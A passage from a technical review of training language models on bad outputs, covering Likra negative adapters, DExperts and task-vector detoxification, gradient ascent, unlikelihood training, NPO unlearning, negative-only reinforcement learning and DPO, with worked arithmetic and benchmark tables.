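To test whether the wrong answers have to be plausible, Hamdan and Yuret trained three negative adapters on the ARC questions. For "Which substance is a compound?", they trained the first adapter on "salt water", a wrong option from the same question. They trained the second on "reduce the energy requirements", a wrong answer to a different ARC question, and the third on "is playing the piano", an ending from HellaSwag. More plausible wrong answers gave better results, but even the HellaSwag endings brought Likra to about 70%, above the 66.3% from SFT alone.

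They also measured how the two adapters shifted probability on test questions. The positive adapter raised the likelihood of correct answers but hardly lowered that of the most likely wrong option. The negative adapter raised the likelihood of wrong options considerably and that of irrelevant ARC answers by a somewhat smaller amount. It also lowered the likelihood of correct answers, although its training data contained none. Both adapters made HellaSwag text less likely as an answer to a science question. Most of the benefit of subtraction therefore comes from lowering the likelihood of plausible wrong options, which SFT on correct answers barely changes.

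### What a few hundred wrong answers could have taught

Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't contain much information about the test questions. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge, hidden by the probability it gave to plausible alternatives, and that negative training reveals it.

Independent evidence supports the first half of this claim on ARC. A table in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) lists Mistral-7B at 60.0% on ARC-Challenge when each option is scored separately. When the prompt included all the options and the model answered with a letter, it reached 78.6% without any fine-tuning, only 2.6 points below Likra. The number of worked examples in the prompt also differed, at 25 and 5 respectively. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) likewise attributes most of ARC-Challenge's apparent difficulty to setups that prevent a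 direct comparison of the options. SFT's 66.3% is low by this standard, and much of Likra's lead over it comes from correcting a scoring method that understates the model's ability.

However, the 78.6% may overstate the model's knowledge of science. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models beat random guessing on ARC when they see the options without the question, so the options contain some clues to the right answer.

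This suggests that the negative adapter may instead have learned how test writers phrase wrong options. HellaSwag is especially vulnerable to this problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports that HellaSwag's creators had GPT-2 generate candidate continuations, filtered them with another model and had crowd workers verify them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to pick the right HellaSwag ending without seeing the passage, reached 87%. It reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset meant to correct HellaSwag's faults, but only 39% on MMLU, which draws on human examinations and where guessing would score 25%.

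The HellaSwag scores in *OLMES* also fit this explanation. Gu and colleagues tested each model both by showing it all the endings at once and by scoring each ending separately, then kept the better result. Mistral-7B's was 83.0%, so showing it all the endings at once didn't uncover hidden knowledge as it had on ARC. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 89.5%, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Likra reached 90.7%. It seems much more likely that the small model's negative adapter learned to recognise machine-written endings than that the model already knew more about everyday events. This is an interpretation, since no one has tested it directly on Likra.

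Style is a weaker explanation for ARC. Wrong answers from other ARC questions have the same style as wrong options from the question itself, but they helped less. The adapter can't have learned the style of ARC's wrong options from the HellaSwag endings, but training on those endings still brought accuracy to about 70%.

A second rival explanation accounts better for that 70%. Some answers are likely whatever the question. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, where the listed answer is "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives most of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and the rarer phrase can then lose to a common but wrong one such as "Puddle". Their correction uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the question makes an answer:

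PMI(y) = log π(y | x) − log π(y | a generic prompt such as "the answer is:")

The PMI score has the same form as Likra's score. Suppose the negative adapter trains on answers drawn at random from other questions. The question then carries no information about the answer, so the adapter can at best learn how common each answer is in general. Subtracting its log-likelihood gives roughly the PMI score. HellaSwag endings would give a cruder estimate, because they come from a different kind of text. This would explain why unrelated endings help a little and borrowed ARC answers help more, but Hamdan and Yuret do not test this explanation, which is inferred from the form of the score.

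PMI scoring alone produces much smaller gains than Likra trained on plausible wrong answers. For the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues report that PMI raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 43.2% with average log-likelihood to 45.5%, but lowered it on HellaSwag from 77.2% to 53.5%. Gu and colleagues compared four scoring rules and found that PMI was the best for ten of 15 models on ARC-Challenge and for none on HellaSwag.

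The PMI explanation is also compatible with latent knowledge, since an answer's general likelihood could mask that knowledge. Latent knowledge is the best-supported explanation for most of the gain on ARC, and the correction for common answers plausibly contributes a few points. On HellaSwag, the style of the wrong endings probably matters more. Training the negative adapter on wrong options without the questions would help test these explanations. If Likra still scored nearly as well, its negative adapter would not need to learn which answers are wrong for which questions.

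### From ranking answers to writing them

Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple-choice questions because Likra can't easily generate text. A likelihood ratio doesn't measure whether an answer is sensible. For example, a good next word with a probability of 50% under the positive adapter and 10% under the negative one has a ratio of 5, while a nonsense word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a ratio of 1,000. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the nonsense word is never an option, but a model writing freely has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

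An older method, DExperts, avoids this problem by keeping the base model in charge. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy, the expert, on non-toxic online comments and another, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. At each position all three models read the text so far, and DExperts combines their logits:

z_new = z_base + α(z_expert − z_anti-expert)

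This multiplies each token's base probability by (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α, then rescales the results to sum to one. Before combining the logits, DExperts removes every token outside the base model's set of likely continuations, including the nonsense word. After combining them, it samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

For example, the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" can continue with "her" or "his". Suppose the base model gives both words the same probability, while the expert gives "her" half the probability that the anti-expert does and gives "his" twice the probability. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, the multipliers are 0.25 for "her" and 4 for "his", so "his" becomes 16 times as likely as "her".

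The test used 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations for each. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, and a larger GPT-2 model measured their perplexity, which is lower when that model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Method, with GPT-2 Large | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| SFT on non-toxic comments (the expert alone) | 46.4% | 40.6 |
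| Base model with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Base model with expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

SFT on non-toxic comments barely reduces toxicity, but subtracting a model trained on toxic ones reduces it a great deal. With only about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, DExperts still cut toxicity to about the level of the strongest earlier method. The benefit was smaller in human ratings than in classifier scores. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent.

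Without the expert, the text becomes much less fluent, whereas Likra lost little without its positive adapter. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in fluency to a less effective contrast. They chose non-toxic comments from the same source as the toxic ones so that both models would learn the same kind of writing. When the base model takes the expert's place, the subtraction presumably penalises the style of online comments along with the toxicity, just as tidiness is penalised in the last column of the 17 × 6 table. Their sentiment experiment shows a similar gap. From neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations 50% of the time on its own, 94% with both extra models and 61% with the anti-expert alone.

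### Subtracting weights instead of probabilities

DExperts has to run the extra models for every token. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, do the subtraction once, in the weights. They fine-tune the base model on bad text, take the difference in weights, called a task vector, and move the base model in the opposite direction:

τ = θ_bad − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base − λτ

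Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and the strength λ is chosen using held-out data. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. Subtracting a task vector trained on highly toxic comments from GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 16.4 to 16.9. SFT on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, at 1.8% and 17.2. Running SFT in reverse on the toxic comments removed all toxic outputs but made the model unusable, with a perplexity above ten billion.

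For small changes, subtracting weights and subtracting log-probabilities are nearly the same operation. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, use the approximation:

log π_base(y) − log π_bad(y) ≈ −τ · ∇log π_base(y)

Task-vector negation moves the weights by −λτ, which adds about λ times the log-probability difference to the base model's log-probability for every text y. This holds only while the changes are small enough for a linear approximation.

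The two methods give different results in practice. Lu and colleagues compared negation with DExperts without its expert, tuning both methods for each model under a limit on perplexity. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, on prompts about groups that the toxic training text didn't cover.

| Model | Before | DExperts, anti-expert only | Task-vector negation |
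|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 82% | 65% | 56% |
| Falcon-7B | 53% | 25% | 47% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Negation works better on OPT but has little effect on LLaMA2 and Falcon. It is also hard to tune, because the same strength (λ = 0.14) gives a perplexity of 26 on OPT, 73 on LLaMA2 and 276 on Falcon.

Lu and colleagues propose generating text for ordinary SFT by contrasting two models. They sample text that is more probable under GPT-2 than under a copy fine-tuned on toxic text, keeping only tokens that are plausible under GPT-2, and fine-tune other models on the result. This lowered LLaMA2's toxicity figure from 49% to 26%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 41.7% to 36.3%. At a lower learning rate, the toxicity figure fell only to 45%.

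Negation has side effects partly because a task vector contains more than the unwanted trait. A model fine-tuned on toxic text also learns about grammar, topics and format, and negation subtracts all of it. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) look for directions in the weights that the toxic task vector shares with those of seven other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B. These other models were trained on material such as physics books and general instructions. They then remove the shared directions from the toxic vector and subtract only what remains.

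Plain negation reduced the toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark only from 79.1 to 73.1, and the average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 35.9 to 31.5. With the shared part removed, toxicity fell to 32.1 and the test average fell only to about 34. On a second toxicity benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, plain negation did better, cutting the score from 51.4 to 17.3, but removing the shared part cut it to 5.9. Damirchi and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Within their own experiments, accuracy on the other tasks fell more slowly as they used more fine-tuned models to identify the shared part, and it suffered most when they used only two.

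## Lowering the probability of bad outputs with no good output to compare

The most direct way to make a bad output less likely is to run SFT on it with the sign of the loss reversed, which researchers call gradient ascent. When Ilharco and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with toxic comments, the model stopped writing toxic text but became unusable. Penalising a reasoning model's own wrong answers uses nearly the same update, yet in some experiments it has worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Much of the difference in results comes from which outputs the trainer penalises and how often.

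### One downward step on one token

Suppose a model is choosing its next token and the trainer wants to make token k less likely. A downward step of size η changes the logits as follows, where p is a token's current probability:

Δz_k = −η(1 − p_k)

Δz_j = +η · p_j for every other token j

For example, suppose the model is about to write the answer to 17 × 6, and the trainer penalises 112 with η = 1:

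| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (penalised) | 50% | −0.50 | 32.4% |
| 102 | 30% | +0.30 | 43.3% |
| 92 | 15% | +0.15 | 18.6% |
| 12 | 5% | +0.05 | 5.6% |

The right answer, 102, had 60% of the probability not assigned to 112, and it receives 76% of the probability that the step frees. But the step contains no information about which answer is right, so if the model had given 92 a higher probability than 102, 92 would have gained the most. The outcome therefore depends on the model's existing probabilities. When the penalised token was already unlikely, the largest gain can go to a wrong answer that the model already rated most likely (the squeezing effect).

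### A loss with no lower bound

Gradient ascent minimises log p_k, which has no lower bound, so training never reaches a minimum. Log p_k is about −0.7 at a probability of 50%, −4.6 at 1% and −13.8 at one in a million. The updates also grow as the token becomes less likely. Each update lowers the token's logit by 0.01η at a probability of 99% and by 0.99η at 1%. Unlike SFT updates, which shrink as the target token becomes more likely, these approach their maximum size and stay near it.

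In a real network, these steps keep changing parameters that also produce all the model's other text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget facts about fictitious authors. Forgetting improved briefly, but then the model's general performance fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

Shared features disappear in the same way. In the example with four answers, the first downward step on B (tidy but wrong) lowered the weight for tidiness by 0.5, and a second step lowers it by 0.62. The model loses tidiness faster as tidy answers become rarer, and the data contain no tidy, correct answer to raise the weight again.

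### Unlikelihood training

An early remedy was a loss that stops pushing once the bad token is unlikely. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. They penalise an unwanted token c with:

L = −log(1 − p_c)

This loss is zero when p_c is zero and can't go lower. Differentiating it gives a downward push of η · p_c on the token's logit, so the push shrinks along with the probability:

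| Probability of the penalised token | Push under gradient ascent | Push under unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01η | 0.99η |
| 50% | 0.50η | 0.50η |
| 1% | 0.99η | 0.01η |

Welleck and colleagues never used this loss alone. During ordinary training on human-written text, they added it to the usual next-token loss, penalising tokens that had already appeared in the passage, except the true next token. They then fine-tuned the model on its own continuations for 1,500 updates, penalising only tokens that belonged to a repeated phrase. Half of these updates still used the earlier training loss.

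When the original model always chose its most likely next token, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats. After both stages, 5.8% were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, and crowd workers preferred the new model's text in 82% of comparisons. The method had two safeguards that penalising whole answers lacks: it penalised only the tokens at fault, and it used human text to teach the model what to write in their place.

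### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) for unlearning, where the trainer has a set of outputs to forget but no preferred replacements. They start from the DPO loss and delete the term for the good output. For a bad output y, this leaves:

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

Here β is a positive constant that controls how quickly the penalty fades. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent direction multiplied by a weight:

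W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start the two models are identical, so W = 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, W falls to 0.54 once the output's log-probability has dropped by 10, and to 0.01 after a drop of 50. With β = 1, it reaches 0.01 after a drop of 5. As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

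The paper that introduced negative preference optimization (NPO) tested it on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one never trained on the forgotten authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed this test. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while preserving most of the model's general performance. The retain loss is ordinary SFT on the authors that the model should remember.

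Giving the retain loss more weight, up to a point, also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates and sentence structure of the answers while NPO removes the facts. The model then wrote fluent answers in the usual form but with wrong details, as a model never trained on those authors would. If this is right, NPO's fading weight slows the loss of shared features, but the retained examples protect them.

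### Penalising a model's own wrong answers

TOFU uses a fixed set of outputs, whereas in reinforcement learning the trainer samples new outputs from the current model at every step, which can lead to very different results. Zhu, Xia and colleagues studied this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using a program that gives right answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1. They split training into positive sample reinforcement, which updates the model only on its right answers, and negative sample reinforcement, which updates it only on its wrong ones.

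They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. For each test problem they then sampled 256 answers and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve at all with many attempts. The table gives some of their results, in percent:

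| Training | MATH: k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME 2025: k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |

Training only on wrong answers, by penalising them, raises MATH accuracy by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO and GRPO. It also scores higher than both methods on pass@16 and pass@256. Reinforcing only right answers improves pass@1 but lowers MATH pass@k well below the starting model's at k = 16 and above. The AIME differences are less certain, because the test has only 30 problems and the lead over GRPO at pass@256 is one problem.

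The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode that produces long reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Penalising wrong answers brought it to 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the untrained model with thinking on. Reinforcing right answers didn't improve it. Since the untrained model could already reach this level with thinking on, the result shows that negative updates can bring out an existing ability but gives little evidence about whether they can create a new one.

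### The effect of sampling from the current model

Sampling from the model during training limits the push against a wrong answer, which the loss alone does not do. As the answer becomes rarer, the trainer penalises it less often. In the one-token case, the average push from penalising token k is p_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the model's probability of producing k, so the push approaches zero as the error disappears. With a fixed dataset, the trainer would penalise the same wrong answer on every pass, however rarely the model still produced it.

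Zhu and colleagues point out that training only slightly lowers the probability of a token that the model already rates near 100%, such as a routine piece of grammar inside a wrong answer, because 1 − p_k is close to zero.

Sampling can protect shared features too. In the four-answer example, half of all answers are tidy, and so are half of the wrong ones. Lowering the probability of D, which is jumbled and wrong, raises the weight for tidiness by as much as lowering the probability of B reduces it. On average, the weight for tidiness doesn't change and the weight for correctness rises by 0.5, so the share of tidy answers stays at 50% while the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 62%.

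For this kind of model, the average change in a feature's weight depends on how much more common the feature is in wrong answers than in the model's overall output. The model's own average therefore replaces the good output as the point of comparison. The model still becomes less tidy if the wrong answers are tidier than average, or if a developer collects only tidy ones.

Reinforcing right answers gives very different results from penalizing wrong ones, even though the two have the same goal. For any prompt, the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so raising the first total is the same as lowering the second, and the exact gradients are equal. The results can differ only because the trainer estimates that gradient from a few samples and takes several steps on each batch.

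Suppose a model has two right answers at 45% each and one wrong answer at 10%, each with its own logit. With η = 1, a training step that raises the first right answer's probability changes the three probabilities to 67%, 25% and 8%. A step that lowers the wrong answer's probability instead changes the original probabilities to 49%, 49% and 3%. Averaged over many samples, both kinds of training raise each right answer's logit by the same 0.045. But each upward step favours whichever right answer the model wrote, so the other appears less often in later samples. Over many steps, the model could be left with a single way of solving each problem.

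This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, but the measurements fit it. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy on test problems fell quickly when they reinforced right answers and stayed close to its original level when they penalised wrong ones. Training on wrong answers also stops once the model solves a problem every time, whereas training on right answers continues.

### Checks that can only prove an answer wrong

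Penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones is useful when no one can confirm that an answer is right. A program that fails one test is faulty, but a program that passes a few tests may still contain bugs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often this happens with Qwen3-4B. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark with an average of about two public tests per problem, 21% of the programs that passed the public tests failed the full test suite. On TACO, another programming benchmark, 65% did. GRPO would reinforce all of these programs.

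Their method, NOPO, penalises the rollouts that fail the check and never reinforces those that pass. For a group of G rollouts, of which c pass, the loss is:

L = (c/G)^γ · (1/G) · Σ L_NPO(y), summed over the failed rollouts

L_NPO is the NPO loss, so the penalty on each failed rollout fades once that rollout becomes unlikely. The factor in front, with γ = 1 by default, scales the penalty for the whole group. If all 16 rollouts fail, the factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If four pass, each of the 12 failures gets a weight of 0.25. The penalty is scaled this way because, when every attempt fails, there is no evidence that the probability taken from the failures will move to better outputs.

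NOPO therefore still involves some comparison, because answers that pass affect the update, though only through their number. With rewards of 0 and 1, subtracting the group's mean would give each failed rollout a score of −c/G, which has the same magnitude as NOPO's default factor.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO, EM-RL and Weighted-REINFORCE. EM-RL only makes the model more confident. Weighted-REINFORCE, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, penalises wrong answers at full weight and reinforces right ones at a tenth of that weight. The first two columns show pass@16 averaged over three programming benchmarks, a logic benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. All figures are percentages.

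| Method | Average, Qwen3-4B | Average, Qwen3-8B | CodeContests, 4B: k = 1 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.85 | 44.94 | 25.04 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 | 37.23 | 48.54 |
| EM-RL | 47.17 | 44.91 | 25.08 | 51.46 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 50.69 | 48.84 | 22.39 | 63.60 |
| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 | 26.87 | 66.95 |

NOPO has the best averages, and with 512 attempts it solves far more CodeContests problems than GRPO. But with one attempt, GRPO leads by more than 10 points and NOPO barely improves on the untrained model. A developer who can run and test many candidate programs would prefer NOPO, but one who needs a single good answer would do better with GRPO, despite its faulty rewards.

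The scaling factor accounts for part of NOPO's gain. On Qwen3-8B, NPO applied directly to failed rollouts averaged 49.35. On Qwen3-4B trained on TACO, NOPO scored 41.4 on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 38.5 for unscaled NPO and 38.7 for plain negative sample reinforcement.

Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems for their main results, though the training used only the partial checks. The transfer tests are therefore better evidence of general improvement. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks rose from 23.7 to 29.5 with NOPO and fell slightly to 23.3 with GRPO.

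NOPO also needs a check that catches a reasonable share of the errors. In the mathematics experiment, the model reviewed its own solutions, and its rejections were usually right, but it caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers. NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points lower with the larger one.

### When a good output is dispensable

Training can do without a good output for comparison mainly when it penalises fresh samples from the current model and the right answer is already among the model's other likely outputs. A good output matters more when the model rarely gets the task right, when the bad outputs come from a fixed collection, or when training runs for a long time.

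*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model must already know the task for negative-only training to help. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. Negative-only training helped mainly on tasks where a model's pass@k was high before training, such as mathematics for Qwen. It helped little on unfamiliar tasks, such as mathematics for Llama and most logic puzzles for both models. Those puzzles could be learned, since ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised Qwen's score on the SynLogic set from 1.5% to 42.6%.

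Memorised test problems could explain some of Qwen's success. Given the first 80% of the text of a problem from the mathematics test AMC23, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 49% of the time, compared with under 5% for Llama. Wu and colleagues think familiarity with the task matters more than leakage, because training with random rewards, which also works on Qwen's mathematics, helped both models on a set of logic puzzles with no sign of leakage.

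A strong model isn't always enough, however. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split between right and wrong answers on three models, and compared the results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, trained on both. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, penalising wrong answers alone only matched DAPO at pass@32. It made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worse at reasoning, although that model had already learned from a strong reasoner's solutions. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeated penalties on likely tokens, which favour the most plausible alternatives at each step, but after enough steps make irrelevant tokens more likely as well.

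The length of training matters for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of negative-only steps, and Xu and colleagues had to keep checkpoints from before the model's entropy began to diverge. NPO's fading weight and NOPO's scaling delay the problem, but neither gives the model a good output to learn from.

There is little evidence outside mathematics, code and logic. *EAPO* (2026) reports that in open-ended question answering, training only on negative samples kept entropy high and produced longer answers, as in mathematics. Negative-only training also raised the reward faster than positive-only training, whereas Tang and colleagues found that it raised the training reward more slowly.

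Even when negative-only training works, adding a little positive training usually helps. Weighted-REINFORCE, which does this, matched PPO's 76.6% accuracy on MATH, kept pass@256 at 96.7%, and avoided the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw in long negative-only runs. Tang and colleagues tried several weightings on Qwen2.5-7B-Math and got the best validation results when they gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones.

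## Training on pairs of good and bad outputs

DPO subtracts a bad output's score from a good one's. A feature that both outputs have contributes to both scores, so what the model learns depends on how the two outputs differ.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from a reinforcement learning problem. In that problem, the trainer maximises a reward r(x, y) minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

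r(x, y) = β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when the trainer subtracts the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), a standard model of comparisons called the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting the policy to the raters' choices then gives the DPO loss:

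L = −log σ(β · m)

m = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The margin m measures how far the good output has gained on the bad one since training began. A gradient step moves the parameters in this direction:

−∇L = β · σ(−β · m) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

The weight σ(−βm) shrinks as the model learns to tell the good output from the bad one. It starts at 0.5 because the margin m starts at zero. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.27 at a margin of 10 and to 0.007 at a margin of 50, so easy pairs soon contribute almost nothing. If the model moves the wrong way, to a margin of −10, the weight rises to 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

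The bracketed term is the direction of the update, an SFT step on the good output minus an SFT step on the bad one. The reference model affects the weight but not this direction.

The loss reaches zero only when the margin is infinite, so increasing the margin always lowers it. The loss sets no target for the probability of either output, and the good output can become less likely during training (likelihood displacement).

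### What cancels in a pair

Suppose a good and a bad answer both begin "17 × 6 = 60 + 42 =", and then one continues with 102 and the other with 112. The model assigns the shared opening the same log-probability in both answers, because the prompt and preceding tokens are the same, so the opening cancels out of the DPO loss and its gradient. Unlike SFT or gradient ascent on the bad answer, DPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of these tokens, although it can still change through updates to shared parameters.

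At the first token that differs, the context is still identical, so part of the gradient cancels here too. Raising 102 and lowering 112 push the logits of all the other tokens by equal amounts in opposite directions, which leaves only +1 on the logit of 102 and −1 on the logit of 112. If the model starts with 50% on 112, 30% on 102, 15% on 92 and 5% on 12, a step of size 1 changes these to 15%, 68%, 13% and 4%. The wrong answer 92, which gained probability when the trainer only penalised 112, now loses some because the pair identifies the token that should replace 112.

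After that point the contexts differ, and shared features cancel only to the extent that their gradients match. Suppose both answers end with a full stop, and the model gives it a probability of 90% after 102 and 60% after 112. The good answer pushes the full stop's logit up by 0.1, and the bad answer pushes it down by 0.4. If the model's internal state is nearly the same in both places, the net push is −0.3, so the model becomes less likely to write a full stop even though both answers had one.

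Averaging over length breaks even the exact case. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO that has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Longer outputs tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so when the good output is the longer one, a loss based on totals has to inflate its probability to rank it first. *MDPO* (2025) gives the SimPO loss as follows, where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin that the good output has to exceed:

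L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Each token in a shared opening now has a coefficient of β/|y⁺| in the good answer and β/|y⁻| in the bad one, and these cancel only when the answers have the same length. If the good answer has 100 tokens and the bad one 200, each opening token gets a net coefficient of 0.01β − 0.005β = 0.005β, half that of the good answer's other tokens. If the lengths are reversed, the net coefficient is −0.005β, so training pushes the opening tokens down as hard as it pushes the good answer's other tokens up. The same happens in length-normalised DPO, which divides each output's change in log-probability by its length.

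The four answers to 17 × 6 show how the choice of pair affects features rather than tokens. Both answers' gradients contain the model's average features, which cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other. This leaves the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The table shows one step from equal probabilities, with the learning rate set so that the weights change by this difference.

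| Pair | Change in weights (tidy, correct) | A: tidy, correct | B: tidy, wrong | C: untidy, correct | D: untidy, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | (0, +1) | 36.6% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 13.4% |
| C over D | (0, +1) | 36.6% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 13.4% |
| A over D | (+1, +1) | 53.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| C over B | (−1, +1) | 19.7% | 7.2% | 53.4% | 19.7% |

Training a model to prefer a correct, tidy answer to a wrong, tidy one raises the share of correct answers to 73% and leaves the share of tidy answers at 50%. If the rejected answer is instead wrong and jumbled, training rewards tidiness as much as correctness, because the label doesn't indicate which of the two made the preferred answer better. Training the model to prefer a correct, jumbled answer to a wrong, tidy one teaches it to write jumbled answers.

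Preferring C to D has the same effect as preferring A to B, even though C and D are both jumbled. SFT on C alone would have changed the weights by (−0.5, +0.5) and made the model's answers less tidy. In this simple model, a developer can use a flawed answer as the preferred one without teaching the flaw, as long as the rejected answer has the same flaw.

### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

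In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis that a language model can improve by training on pairs whose preferred answers are no better than its own, as long as those answers are better than the rejected ones. For the hypothesis to hold, the model must become better than the preferred answers, and SFT on those answers must fail to help.

They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models, scored by GPT-4. They removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

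| Student | Before | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The 8B model loses 7.8 points with SFT on the preferred answers and gains 0.6 with DPO, which trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Its largest losses under SFT are in following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, falls from 78.2 to 59.9 with SFT and rises to 81.1 with DPO. All the SFT learning rates that Geng and colleagues tried in this experiment were higher than their highest DPO rate, so a lower SFT rate might have done less damage.

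A second experiment controlled the difference exactly. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with bold section headings and counted the headings. Before training, it wrote an average of 5.9. They then trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 headings | none used | 24.6 |
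| SFT | 3 headings | none used | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | none used | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

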